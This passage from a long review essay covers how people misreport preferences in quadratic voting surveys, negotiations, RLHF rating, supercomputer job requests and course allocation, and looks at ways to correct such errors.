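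Kaplow and Kominers (2017), in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?*, doubt that people in large electorates will behave as the theory of quadratic voting predicts. One person's votes hardly ever decide a large election, so people turn out for other reasons, and those reasons may also affect how many votes they cast.

A budget of credits limits how much a person can claim in total, but it does not make each claim true. Someone who cares ten times as much as their neighbour about every issue will cast exactly the same votes. Letting people buy votes with money could reveal the difference, but richer people can afford more votes.

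### Survey answers under a budget

Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic voting in the wild*, compared quadratic voting with a Likert scale, an ordinary survey scale, here with seven steps from "very strongly against" to "very strongly in favor". They randomly assigned American voters to rate ten policy proposals on the scale (1,095 people), spend 100 credits on them (1,048), or do both (1,055).

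In the group that did both, 13.1 percent gave the strongest possible answer on at least eight proposals on the Likert scale. Only 7.2 percent cast three or more votes on that many proposals, which the researchers counted as equally strong. The budget allowed this, because three votes on all ten proposals would have used 90 credits. People using credits also revised their answers about five times on average, compared with once on the scale.

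People who cast more votes also showed more interest in acting. Among people who strongly favoured a proposal on the Likert scale, 42 percent asked for information on how to take action. Among those who voted with credits, the figure was lower for people who cast three votes and higher for people who cast more. But requesting information only took ticking a box, so it is weak evidence of how much someone cares.

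The budget also seems to have created some false answers. Fewer people than expected cast zero votes on a proposal, and Quarfoot and colleagues suspect that some people used up leftover credits by buying single votes on issues they were neutral about. People rated the credit survey slightly lower than the ordinary one (7.9 against 8.5 out of 10), and some complained that they could not express how they truly felt.

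A later experiment, *Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024), used more demanding measures of behaviour. It randomly assigned 3,551 Americans to a Likert scale, the same scale with a follow-up question about personal importance, or quadratic voting. Respondents then decided whether to donate part of a $100 lottery prize, if they won it, to groups campaigning on guns or immigration. Four months later, some could also write to their senators about abortion and the minimum wage. Quadratic votes predicted donations significantly better than Likert answers did. For the letters to senators, the estimated links were at least twice as strong as for the Likert scale, but this smaller sample did not establish that quadratic voting predicted behaviour better than the Likert scale with the importance question.

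Quadratic voting also had drawbacks. About 6 percent of respondents dropped out, compared with 1 percent in the other groups. Cavaillé and colleagues found that it increased noise as well as useful information, perhaps because 100 credits were too few for some people and too many for others.

Neither survey determined any policy, so respondents could not sway a result. Cavaillé and colleagues suggest that some people exaggerate on ordinary scales out of party loyalty, such as by claiming to feel strongly about abortion because strong Democrats are supposed to. This motive differs from the renter's. The experiments show that scarce credits change what people report, but not that the original answers were strategic.

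### False priorities in negotiation

Negotiators can gain by pretending to want something they don't. Suppose a landlord and a tenant both want a lease to start in March. If the tenant pretends to prefer May, agreeing to March looks like a concession, and the tenant can ask for a lower rent in return. O'Connor and Carnevale (1997), in *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, found that participants in a laboratory simulation used this tactic in 28 percent of their negotiations. Some lied about their preference, and others kept quiet about it when the other side offered what they wanted. The tactic led to favourable deals. It was more common among self-interested participants and less common when both sides realised that they wanted the same thing.

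Gratch, Nazari and Johnson (2016), in *The Misrepresentation Game*, worked out how far such a lie can go while the deal still looks fair. In their example, a man and a woman divide three apples and three oranges. Every piece of fruit is worth $5 to him, while she values apples at $10 each and doesn't want oranges. If both are honest, a fair deal gives her two apples and him the rest, so each gets a share they value at $20. If she instead understates how much she wants apples and claims to like all fruit equally, she can take the three apples and leave him the three oranges. He thinks they each got $15 worth of fruit, but her share is worth $30 to her.

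In the fixed-pie lie, a negotiator claims to have the same priorities as the other side. This fits the common assumption that one side's gain must be the other's loss. It is the best lie available when the liar knows the other side's priorities, each side's values follow from its ranking of the issues, and every issue can be divided in the same number of ways. The advantage is less reliable when the liar has to learn those priorities by asking questions and answering some in return, and in simulations honesty sometimes did better.

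Gratch and colleagues tested whether the fixed-pie lie works by showing 75 online participants a scripted negotiation over fruit that ended with an offer. The offer was always the same, but 88 percent accepted it from an opponent who told the lie and 58 percent from an honest one. Participants only imagined that they were negotiating, and the study didn't measure how often people tell the lie. Nazari and Gratch, in *Predictive Models of Malicious Behavior in Human Negotiations*, found the same pattern in recordings of people negotiating face to face, where dishonest negotiators won while seeming fair. The liars also gave signals that an algorithm could use to detect them.

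People may also have a program lie for them. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* by Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020), participants chose the tactics of a software agent that would negotiate for them with real money at stake. Before launching it, they negotiated with what they thought was another person's agent. Those who faced a tough negotiator became much more willing to have their agent lie. How willing people are to misreport therefore depends on what they expect from the other side as well as on what they could gain by lying.

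### Raters who want to steer an AI model

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a program estimates a reward function (in effect, a utility function) from their choices, and developers train the model to produce answers that score highly on it. Raters who want the model to take their side therefore have a reason to misreport which answers they prefer.

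Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two raters and two possible behaviours. Each rater cares about only one feature of the answers, say brevity for one and warmth for the other. The training method picks the behaviour with the higher total across the two raters.

| | Behaviour A | Behaviour B |
|---|---|---|
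| True value to the brevity rater | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| True value to the warmth rater | 0.5 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 0.75 |
| Value the brevity rater reports | 0 | 0.75 |
| Reported total | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The brevity rater pretends to dislike warmth and so gets B instead of A, gaining 0.25 while the other rater loses 0.5. In the worst case, one dishonest rater among many can make the result almost worthless to the group by claiming to care about a feature that matters to nobody.

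A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by lying, whatever the others report. The paper's main theorem implies that for any strategyproof method with k raters, the model in some cases achieves no more than about 1/k of the best possible average benefit. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result which implies that a strategyproof voting rule for three or more options must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. If five raters have five different favourites but all rank the same answer a very close second, that answer would give the group a total benefit of almost 5, while following one rater would give it about 1.

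The method avoids this limit by adding assumptions. Each rater's reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and raters must choose between answers with probabilities that depend on the difference in reward. Developers must also be able to adjust each feature independently, for instance by making answers shorter without making them less warm. The method then estimates every rater's weights and takes the median for each feature. A rater who wants more warmth than the median gains nothing by exaggerating, because raising a weight already above the median does not change the median.

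Errors in the estimated weights leave a small incentive to lie. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is limited by:

gain from lying ≤ constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and κ is larger when the comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour less well. Quadrupling n halves the limit if the coverage stays the same.

The median protects against exaggeration by ignoring how strongly raters feel, even when they aren't exaggerating. If three raters give a feature weights of 1, 1 and −10, the median is 1 and the model will favour the feature, although the average is about −2.7. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the result approaches the best average benefit with enough raters and data, but their proof relies on the median being close to the average, which fails if a minority cares much more than everyone else.

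Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, make a similar trade-off. One of their methods reduces each person's preferences to a vote for one of two answers on every question the model will face, so claiming a stronger preference has no extra effect. Another follows the preferences of one person chosen at random. They assume that developers already have a report of each person's preferences, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues also address errors that arise when a program infers preferences from comparisons. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests asking raters for richer labels, which could help developers recognise groups with different preferences but may also give strategic raters more to distort.

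All of this concerns what raters could gain by exaggerating, and gives little evidence of how often they try. Slanted ratings don't prove that raters are exaggerating on purpose. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the raters with the most inconsistent answers, mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, but people can be inconsistent without trying to steer the model.

### Telling strategy from sincere bias

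The best way to tell deliberate from unintentional overstatement is to vary the incentive and see whether the overstatement changes. Researchers could randomly tell some flatmates that their scores will decide which flat they take, and others that the landlord has already decided. Any overstatement in the second group is then unlikely to be strategic. One reason to include this group is hypothetical bias, which arises even though people usually have nothing to gain from overstating.

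A difference between the groups could also arise because people think harder when their answers count. Replacing a rating scale with a budget is an even less certain test, because a budget restricts both sincere and strategic answers. Gratch and colleagues suggest that a negotiator test a suspicious claim by offering the reverse deal. If the woman really likes all fruit equally, she should be just as happy with three oranges as with three apples.

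Score voting allows a similarly precise test, because the direction in which a strategic voter misstates a score depends on which options are in the lead. Researchers could tell renters which two flats are ahead in a vote and then change the pair. A strategic renter who prefers B to A and A to C should lower A's score when its rival is B and raise it when its rival is C, but someone who sincerely overrates A has no reason to change the score.

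## Records of resource requests to computer schedulers

People who share a supercomputer must state how much time and memory each job needs, and the machine records how much the job uses. These records cover millions of real requests, most of them far larger than the jobs needed. Researchers can compare each request with actual use, so they don't need a survey or an experiment to estimate what the job needed.

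### How a time limit affects the queue

In batch scheduling, users submit jobs to a queue and a program called the scheduler decides when each one starts. For each job, the user requests a number of processors, a time limit, and usually an amount of memory. If the job reaches its time limit before finishing, the scheduler kills it and the user can lose the work.

Starting jobs strictly in order of arrival leaves processors idle. Suppose a machine has ten processors and job A will occupy six of them for two hours. Job B is next in the queue and needs all ten, so four processors sit idle until A ends. Backfilling lets a smaller job from further back use them, provided it won't delay B. A four-processor job with a one-hour limit can start at once, but one with a three-hour limit has to wait, even if it would finish in 20 minutes. Tsafrir (2006), in *Modeling, Evaluating, and Improving the Performance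 of Supercomputer Scheduling*, cites a study of five supercomputers over 11 years in which backfilling raised average utilization from 40–60 percent to around 70 percent.

An inflated time limit protects a job from being killed but can make it wait longer. It doesn't move the job up the queue, so users have little reason to misreport strategically, as people might to win a vote or negotiation.

### How much people request and use

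*Machine Learning-Based Runtime Prediction and Energy Optimization for HPC Job Scheduling* analyses 7.3 million completed jobs from Eagle, a supercomputer at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL). The median job used 6.7 percent of its requested time. Users typically asked for four hours, but the median run time was 10.6 minutes.

The size of the gap varies between systems. *SafeWall* (Xu, Papka and Lan, 2026) reports a median of 36.5 percent for Theta, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, and about 3.5 percent for MetaCentrum, the Czech national computing grid.

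*IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (Cochard and Simon, 2026) contains a year of records from a French centre for particle physics and astrophysics. The median completed job used about 10 percent of its time limit. On the main group of machines, jobs reserved 95 percent of the memory but used 50 percent, and reserved 69 percent of the processor time but used 41 percent. The unused memory matters more than the unused processor time because at busy times the centre usually runs out of memory before it runs out of processors.

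The French data cover almost 45 million jobs, but one group of users submitted more than a third of them, so a median across jobs partly reflects that group's habits. The memory records give only each job's peak use, and a software change made the readings for 14.6 million jobs far too high. Both problems with the memory records tend to make memory use look higher than it was.

The smaller VISPA cluster at RWTH Aachen University shows a similar pattern. In *Enabling users to work sustainably on shared institute computing resources*, Eich, Erdmann and colleagues (2026) examined jobs submitted from June to August 2025. More than half used less than 50 percent of the memory they had reserved.

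Some of the unused time probably comes from failed jobs rather than padding. In *Utilization, Predictability, Workloads, and User Runtime Estimates in Scheduling the IBM SP2*, Mu'alem and Feitelson (2001) found many jobs that used almost none of their requested time because they ended within 90 seconds, probably after failing to load. The French median leaves out jobs recorded as failed, but a badly written script can crash and still be recorded as completed.

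Cochard and Simon also report that the median rises above 20 percent when longer jobs are given more weight, and they suggest this is because users study their long jobs more carefully. But some of the rise is automatic, because when two jobs have the same four-hour limit, the one that runs longer uses more of it.

Users who request time and memory are stating how much a job needs, not how much they value it. A student testing a script and a researcher facing a deadline may both ask for four hours, and their requests don't show whose job is worth more. Padding a time limit exaggerates only the job's needs, so these records support claims about overstated value, such as a renter overrating a flat, only by analogy.

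### Padding as a hedge

A time limit higher than the expected run time can be sensible. Suppose a job takes one hour in 95 percent of runs and four hours in the rest. If the user requested the average run time, 1.15 hours, the scheduler would kill one run in twenty. If each killed run loses the user 20 hours of time, the expected loss is 0.05 × 20 = 1 hour. The user should therefore request four hours unless the longer limit adds more than an hour to the wait. Most runs will then use 25 percent of the requested time, even though the user knows the distribution of run times exactly.

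The extra wait is often negligible. At the French centre, half of all jobs started within 17 seconds of becoming ready to run, although the average wait was 44 minutes. Eich and colleagues give the same explanation for padded memory requests. A job can fail if it needs more memory than the user reserved.

Much of the harm from overstated requests falls on other users, whose jobs can't use the reserved memory. One of Eich and colleagues' simulations was based on a real job that used 1,023 megabytes of memory and an average of six processor cores, though its user had reserved 8,000 megabytes and 16 cores. Exact requests would have let the cluster run roughly two to four times as many copies of the job at once. But in a replay of 11 days when the machines were idle about 90 percent of the time, exact requests saved essentially no energy.

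Fear of having a job killed does not appear to be the main reason users pad their runtime estimates. In *Are User Runtime Estimates Inherently Inaccurate?*, Lee, Schwartzman and colleagues (2004) removed the threat of killing and offered a tangible reward for accuracy. About half of the users improved their estimates, but average accuracy did not rise substantially.

This is the best evidence that padding is more than a hedge, since users who knew their run times could have earned the reward by stating them. But it doesn't show that they believed their original figures. People who had already chosen a time limit may have stayed close to it, as the students in the ski study seem to have done with the price of the other trip. Others may not have thought the reward worth the effort of checking old jobs.

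Users also sometimes request too little time. In Mu'alem and Feitelson's logs from three IBM supercomputers, between 4 and 13 percent of jobs used their whole limit and were then killed. A few users may have planned this, because some programs save their progress and can resume later. But if users were adding a cautious margin to good estimates, fewer jobs should have been killed. Many users probably didn't know how long their jobs would take.

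### Round numbers and maximum requests

People choose from a small set of time limits. Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson found in *Modeling User Runtime Estimates* that five values, such as ten minutes or one hour, covered half of all jobs, and about 20 values covered 90 percent. At the San Diego Supercomputer Center, the median user chose only three different limits in the whole log. Users are simplifying as well as overstating, because they give the same limit to jobs of very different lengths.

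The longest time allowed was always a popular choice. At the Cornell Theory Center, 24 percent of jobs requested the maximum of 18 hours. Tsafrir and colleagues think users request the maximum because they can't predict the run time and want to be safe. Such a request is not an estimate multiplied by a personal safety factor, so dividing it by a constant won't recover the estimate.

The maximum can also make users look better informed than they are. A job that runs for 17 hours under an 18-hour maximum must use at least 94 percent of its requested time, so the maximum alone guarantees high accuracy for the longest jobs. Earlier researchers had noticed that requests for long jobs were more accurate and looked for an explanation in how the jobs progressed.

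### Why overestimates seemed to help

Mu'alem and Feitelson expected backfilling to work best with exact run times. To test this, they replayed the logs in a simulator, replacing each user's requested run time with a random one between the job's true run time and some multiple of it. They measured slowdown, the time from submission to completion divided by the run time, so a one-hour job that finishes three hours after submission has a slowdown of 3. They counted run times under ten seconds as ten seconds.

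| Time limits in the simulation | Cornell | Stockholm | San Diego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact run times | 4.10 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| Random, between one and four times the run time | 3.04 | 62.7 | 76.3 |
| Users' real requests | 3.82 | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| Users' real requests, doubled | 3.5 | 80.0 | 88.1 |

On two of the three machines, random overestimates gave a lower average slowdown than exact run times, and doubling the real requests also reduced slowdown. On the third, San Diego's, both changes increased slowdown, though doubling the real requests slightly reduced the average time to completion. Other researchers found similar benefits from overestimates, and the idea spread that inaccurate requests do no harm.

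Tsafrir's dissertation, which draws on joint work with Feitelson, traces the benefit to a change in which jobs go first. In the ten-processor example, a 30-minute job that needs four processors might arrive when job A has ten minutes left. With exact limits, the new job can't start, because it would delay B by 20 minutes. If every limit is twice the true run time, A appears to have 130 minutes left and the new job appears to need 60. The scheduler therefore starts the new job, and B waits 20 minutes longer than it would with exact limits.

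A three-hour job would appear to need six hours and still wouldn't fit. Doubling therefore favours short jobs, which lowers the average slowdown but disadvantages large jobs like B. A scheduler could favour short jobs openly, without using false run times. Tsafrir also found that the scheduler performed better after doubling when the original figures were more accurate. If ignorance helped, one would expect it to perform worse.

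The random errors also differed from the errors people make. If every estimate is between one and four times the true run time, a one-hour job always has a longer estimate than a one-minute job, but real users may request four hours for both. Tsafrir and colleagues argue that the random model therefore gives the scheduler valuable information about how the jobs rank by length, which real requests often lack. Mu'alem and Feitelson had already noticed that real requests usually gave worse results than their random ones.

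Letting more users ask for the maximum is a more realistic way to make requests worse. The scheduler can rarely fit these jobs into gaps, so it behaves more like a first-come, first-served queue and performance falls. In studies that add artificial errors to people's reports, errors that make different values look alike can therefore do much more damage than errors of the same average size that preserve the order of the true values.

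### Correcting requests without killing more jobs

The French centre corrects for padding without changing anyone's request. It lists its main machines as having about 30 percent more memory than they do, so the scheduler can allocate more memory than exists. This usually works because people overestimate their needs and jobs don't all reach their peak at once. When memory does run out, the system kills some jobs and restarts them later, including jobs that stayed within their limits.

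Correcting time limits is harder because the scheduler kills jobs that exceed them. Mu'alem and Feitelson predicted each job's run time as the average for similar past jobs plus one and a half standard deviations. The predictions were more accurate than users' requests, but 19 percent were too low, so the scheduler would have killed those jobs.

In Tsafrir's solution, the scheduler still kills a job that reaches the user's limit, but it plans the queue with its own prediction, the average run time of that user's last two jobs. If a job outlasts the prediction, the scheduler raises the prediction and lets the job continue. In simulations, this change together with a rule that tries the shortest jobs first when filling gaps improved performance by up to a factor of two.

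SafeWall instead recommends a new time limit, made up of a predicted run time and a safety margin. Xu and colleagues look at past jobs that ran longer than predicted and find the margin that would have covered 90 percent of them. They calculate one such margin for all users and one for each user, then combine the two:

margin = n/(n + 10) × user's margin + 10/(n + 10) × general margin

Here n is the number of that user's past jobs that ran longer than predicted. If a user has 30 such jobs, a personal margin of 20 minutes and a general margin of 8 minutes, the user's margin is 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 8 = 17 minutes. A user with no such jobs gets the general margin of 8 minutes.

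On Theta, the margin reduced the share of limits that were too low from 47.85 percent to 4.31 percent and raised the average error from 57 to 92 seconds. On four other systems, the share fell from about 48 or 49 percent to between 4.9 and 6.8 percent. Adding just 30 seconds to every prediction for Theta reduced its share to 7.05 percent, so most of the original underestimates were 30 seconds or less.

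SafeWall's 4.31 percent is still high compared with the users' own record. Their padding was wasteful, but it protected their jobs. In the full Theta log, only 0.1 percent of jobs lacked a true run time because they hit their limit or for a similar reason.

*Evaluating Runtime Prediction and Conservative Walltime Policies in HPC Systems* (Romero-Ugalde, Faqir-Rhazoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious rule called SAFE. It halves the requested time only when the predicted run time is less than 10 percent of the request. For example, SAFE would cut a four-hour request to two hours if the predicted run time were ten minutes. If a job is unlike any in the recent records, a second version of the rule multiplies the prediction by 1.5 before comparing it with the request.

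The table compares these rules on records from Eagle and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Excess time is the requested time that jobs did not use.

| Rule | Fugaku: excess time removed | Fugaku: jobs killed | Eagle: excess time removed | Eagle: jobs killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the prediction as the limit | 55.55% | 41.13% | 61.82% | 31.70% |
| Cut every request by a fifth | 26.10% | 8.08% | 22.75% | 2.30% |
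| SAFE | 19.19% | 1.10% | 31.63% | 1.03% |
| SAFE, more cautious with new jobs | 19.71% | 0.91% | 26.01% | 0.58% |

Cutting every request by a fifth removed more excess time on Fugaku than either version of SAFE, but killed at least seven times as many jobs. A uniform cut penalises the minority of users whose requests were accurate. SAFE largely avoids this by acting only when the prediction and the request differ greatly.

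These corrections depend on past behaviour continuing. In the study of 7.3 million Eagle jobs, a model trained and tested on a random mix of jobs from all years explained 60 percent of the variation in run times. When the researchers trained models on jobs from before 2022 and tested them on later ones, the best model explained only 23 percent. However, requests were so inflated that even with a 200 percent safety margin, the predictions would have removed 64.8 percent of the excess processor-hours.

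Neither the SafeWall study nor the SAFE study simulated a full scheduler, so their results don't show how much sooner jobs would start. Both also used old records, in which users had no chance to react to the new rule. A user who learns that the system halves four-hour requests for short jobs can start requesting eight hours.

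## Reporting preferences to a course-allocation program

Unlike the time a supercomputer job uses, the value a student would have placed on a different timetable isn't recorded anywhere. Even so, researchers have studied reporting errors in course allocation unusually thoroughly. They have measured the errors of real students in a laboratory, built a model that roughly reproduces them, and used the model to test a correction.

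### How the program picks a schedule

In 2011 Wharton, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania, was looking for a replacement for the auction in which its students bid for courses with points. Budish and Kessler (2016), in *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, tested a program that works in four steps:

1. Each student enters a value from 1 to 100 for every course section they would like to take. The program counts a blank as 0. The student can also enter an adjustment for any pair of sections, which the program adds if a schedule contains both.
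2. The program gives every student 5,000 points of artificial money, plus a small random amount to break ties.
3. It searches for prices at which the number of students buying each course roughly matches the number of seats.
4. It buys each student the schedule with the highest reported value among those the student can afford.

The reported value of a schedule is a sum:

value of schedule = values of its courses + adjustments for pairs of its courses

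Suppose a student values two accounting courses at 60 and 55, but they overlap so much that taking both is worth no more than taking the better one. An adjustment of −55 expresses this, because 60 + 55 − 55 = 60. Without it, the program would score the pair at 115 and might buy both.

The program uses these numbers only to rank schedules, so a student who doubled every value and adjustment would get the same courses. Students have little reason to misreport, because one student hardly affects prices in a large school, and at given prices a false report can only lead the program to buy a worse schedule. Most errors are therefore probably unintentional.

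### What 132 students reported

Budish and Kessler wanted to know whether students could report their preferences accurately enough for the program to beat the auction. They used the students' own preferences because assigned values, like those in the ski study, could not have answered this question. A student who is told that marketing is worth 80 only has to type 80. The benchmark was a set of pairwise choices, in which a student looked at two complete schedules and said which one they preferred.

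The participants, 132 Wharton MBA students, chose from 25 course sections planned for the next semester. Each student built one schedule with the auction and another with the new program, and had ten minutes to enter values for the program. About 50,000 schedules were possible, too many for anyone to rank. Each student then answered up to 19 questions comparing pairs of schedules: the student's own two, the student's and a classmate's, or the student's and one the program would have bought on a larger or smaller budget. Nobody actually received the courses, so carelessness may explain some of the errors.

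On average, students valued 12.45 of the 25 courses. They made a median of 0 and a mean of 1.08 pairwise adjustments, out of 300 possible. These figures are consistent with drastic simplification, but the researchers had recommended valuing at least 12 courses, and the median student valued exactly 12. Students may also have left some courses blank because they didn't want them.

The reports matched 84.41 percent of the pairwise choices, and 92.11 percent of those in which the student strongly preferred one schedule. When they didn't match, the reported value of the chosen schedule was a median of 13.35 percent lower than that of the rejected one. About three-quarters of the students contradicted their reports at least once, so the errors were not limited to a few careless people.

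The table compares the two systems by both measures. A student envied a classmate if they preferred the classmate's schedule to their own.

| | By pairwise choice | By reported values |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the new program's schedule | 56 | 79 |
| Preferred the auction's schedule | 42 | 35 |
| Got the same schedule from both | 17 | 17 |
| Had no clear preference | 17 | 1 |
| Envied fewer classmates under the new program | 40 | 35 |
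| Envied fewer classmates under the auction | 23 | 4 |
| Envied nobody under either | 65 | 93 |
| Envied equally many under both | 4 | 0 |

The lead of 56 to 42 is weak evidence for the new program. Its one-sided p-value is 0.094, and a two-sided test would double that. Budish and Kessler put more weight on the overall pattern, in which the new program won in six of the eight laboratory sessions, tied in the other two, and produced less envy.

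By the reported values, the new program would have won 79 to 35. Budish and Kessler treat this as an upper limit on how well it could do if students reported accurately, and conclude that mistakes did substantial harm. But even random errors would produce part of this difference, because the program picks the schedule with the highest reported value. If a student types 90 for marketing instead of 70, the program is more likely to buy marketing and will then overrate the schedule that contains it. The same thing can happen to negotiators who bargain for options they have accidentally given too many points.

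### Ranking courses and saying how much better one is

Students were worse at reporting how much they preferred one course to another than at reporting which they preferred. Budish and Kessler separated the two by checking whether a student's ranking of courses was enough to determine which of two schedules had the higher total value. If one schedule contains the student's first, third, fifth, seventh and ninth choices and the other contains the second, fourth, sixth, eighth and tenth, the first schedule must have the higher total. If one contains the first, second, eighth, ninth and tenth choices and the other contains the third to seventh, which total is higher depends on how much the student values each course.

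Reports were 21 percentage points more likely to contradict the student's choice when the ranking of a pair depended on this cardinal information. Part of this gap arises because such pairs tend to be closer in value, but 15 points remained after the analysis controlled for the difference in reported value.

The few adjustments that students made did not noticeably reduce accuracy. Some omissions were due to the form rather than the student. A student who wanted at most one of five similar courses would have had to enter ten adjustments. Students also could not put a value on having at least one class every day from Monday to Thursday, or on avoiding long gaps between classes. Contradictions were about 6 percentage points more common when the schedule with the lower reported value had one of these features and the other schedule lacked it, though this result was only marginally significant.

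A form that allows more detail also takes more effort to fill in. Wharton's committee thought further options would make the form too complicated. *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms* (2025) asked students only about single courses, to avoid overloading them, and used 700 responses.

Wharton introduced the new program in 2013 under the name Course Match, and trained students to think about how strongly they preferred one course to another. The share of students satisfied with their schedule rose from 45 percent in the auction's last year to 64 percent in the program's first. The training and the program began together, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

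### A model of the mistakes

In *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation*, Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2022) turned the laboratory results into a response model, which gives the probability of each report given the student's true utility. Each simulated student has a complete set of true preferences and makes four kinds of mistake when reporting them.

| Mistake | Calibrated size |
|---|---|
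| Leaving out the value of a course, starting with the least valued | 0.5 chance |
| Leaving out an adjustment for two courses that the student did value | 0.48 chance |
| Random error in a reported value | standard deviation of 23 points |
| Random error in a reported adjustment | up to 20 percent either way |

For values and adjustments that the student does report, the formulas are:

reported value = true value + e, with e drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 23

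reported adjustment = true adjustment × (1 + e), with e drawn evenly from −0.2 to 0.2

The researchers chose these figures to make the simulated students resemble Wharton students. On average, the simulated students valued 12.49 courses and made 0.98 adjustments. Their reports matched 81 percent of pairwise choices, with a median gap of 15.52 percent when they did not match. The reports were therefore slightly less accurate than those of the real students.

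Two assumptions may make the simulated reports worse than the real ones. The model treats every blank as a value the student forgot, though some real students may have left a course blank because they had no interest in it. The calibration also attributes every mismatch to errors in the reports, though some of the pairwise choices must have been wrong. Of the 115 Wharton students who got different schedules from the two systems, 17 answered inconsistently when asked the same question twice with the schedules in reverse order. They could not answer that the schedules were equally good, so some may have been indifferent.

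In the model, students omit preferences but don't systematically overstate them. The errors in reported values average zero, so a student is as likely to report too little for a course as too much, and the blanks lower the overall average. No simulated student inflates the value of a course because they want it very much. Researchers could look for such inflation in real data by testing whether mismatches tend to involve schedules that contain the student's favourite course but that the student turns down.

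Errors that average zero can still lead the program to overvalue what it buys. In an example from Soumalias and colleagues, a student wants two of four courses, but the student's budget doesn't cover courses 1 and 2 together.

| | Course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 | Course 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price, as a share of the budget | 60% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| True value | 85 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| Reported value | 75 | 77 | 42 | 45 |
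| Estimate after one comparison | 80 | 72 | 42 | 45 |
| Estimate after two comparisons | 80 | 72 | 47 | 40 |

The reported values add up to 239 and the true ones to 245, so the student slightly understated the courses overall. But the program buys courses 2 and 4, which have a reported value of 122 and a true value of only 110. The best affordable pair, courses 1 and 3, has a true value of 135.

### Correcting reports with a few comparisons

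The last two rows of the table show the correction that Soumalias and colleagues propose. After the student fills in the form, the program asks whether they would rather have courses 1 and 4 or courses 2 and 4. The student picks 1 and 4, so the program raises its estimate for course 1 and lowers the one for course 2. It then asks whether they would rather have courses 1 and 3 or courses 1 and 4, and the student picks 1 and 3. The program now ranks all the affordable pairs correctly and buys the best one, although its estimates for courses 1, 2 and 3 are still a few points off.

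The full version trains a separate neural network for each student. The network first learns from the values on the form, and gives any course left blank a provisional value below the student's lowest reported value instead of 0. It then learns from the comparisons, using the choice-survey formula with its own estimates of the two schedules' values as the utilities. Training fits the network more closely to the comparisons than to the form, because the researchers expect students to make fewer mistakes when comparing schedules.

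The program keeps a ranked list of the schedules the student has already compared. It finds the affordable new schedule with the highest estimated value and asks the student to compare it with one in the middle of the list. Each answer halves the part of the list where the new schedule could belong. After 25 questions, the program has ranked at least ten schedules, which shows the student's preference in at least 45 pairs.

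Soumalias and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated students and 25 courses. The table gives average utility as a percentage of what students would get if the program knew their full preferences. The settings differ in how many courses are widely popular. In the last setting, a schedule's value is the sum of its course values.

| | Nine popular courses | Six popular courses | Nine popular courses, simple sums |
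|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that match pairwise choices (84% at Wharton) | 81% | 83% | 84% |
| Form filled in without mistakes | 98.8 | 98.8 | 100 |
| Form filled in with mistakes | 79.3 | 83.8 | 85.5 |
| With mistakes, plus 10 comparisons | 87.6 | 89.4 | 93.2 |
| With mistakes, plus 20 comparisons | 90.2 | 91.2 | 94.9 |

In the researchers' main setting, with nine popular courses, mistakes cut average utility from 98.8 to 79.3 percent of the ideal. Ten comparisons recovered 8.3 points of the loss, and twenty recovered 10.9. The worst-off student lost more, falling from 72.7 to 41.5 percent, and ten comparisons raised that to 52.2 percent. The losses are this large partly because the program searches thousands of schedules and tends to pick one whose value the errors have overstated.

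The loss from mistakes was also largest in the main setting, at 19.5 points. It was 15 points with six popular courses, where the simulated students resembled the Wharton students more closely. With simple sums it was 14.5 points, but those students valued only 9.49 courses on average, fewer than the real ones. A similar rate of mismatches can therefore mean different losses depending on students' true preferences, which the laboratory data don't establish.

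The near-perfect result for a form filled out without mistakes also depends on the simulated preferences, which fit the form well. Some of the Wharton students probably cared about features they could not enter.

Comparisons between randomly chosen schedules barely helped. Ten of them raised average utility from 79.3 to 79.9 percent, but in the setting with six popular courses they lowered it slightly, from 83.8 to 82.9 percent. After a few random questions, the network could predict more than 90 percent of the answers, so it learned little from further ones. It predicted only 50 to 60 percent of the answers to the carefully chosen questions.

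These results assume that students answer every comparison correctly. In a separate test, the researchers made 16 percent of the answers wrong. In the main setting, ten comparisons then raised average utility by 6.2 percent instead of 10.5 percent. With six popular courses, they raised it by 3.5 percent.

Soumalias and colleagues consider 16 percent an extremely high error rate. The repeated question at Wharton gives a rough check on this. If each answer is wrong with probability p, independently of the other, a student gives inconsistent answers with probability 2p(1 − p). A rate of 17 in 115 then implies that about 8 percent of the answers were wrong, which is well inside the tested range. But the program is designed to ask questions whose answers it can't predict. Many of these will be close calls or involve several trade-offs, and people make more mistakes with such choices, as the experiment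 with phone plans showed.

The test also made the wrong answers random. If students give too much weight to a schedule's most prominent feature when choosing, as people did with the highway safety programs, their answers will repeat the same error and the network will learn it. Soumalias and colleagues suggest a field test in which students compare the schedule they received with the one they would have received without the extra questions. That would show whether students prefer the corrected schedules, but it would use the same kind of pairwise choice as the correction and could share its bias.

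### Letting a language model answer for the student

Twenty comparisons on top of a long form is a lot to ask of a student. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested having a language model answer comparisons for the student instead. The student describes what they want in ordinary words, and the model uses the description to answer about 300 comparisons. The description can include wishes that don't fit on the form, such as a day off or morning laboratory classes.

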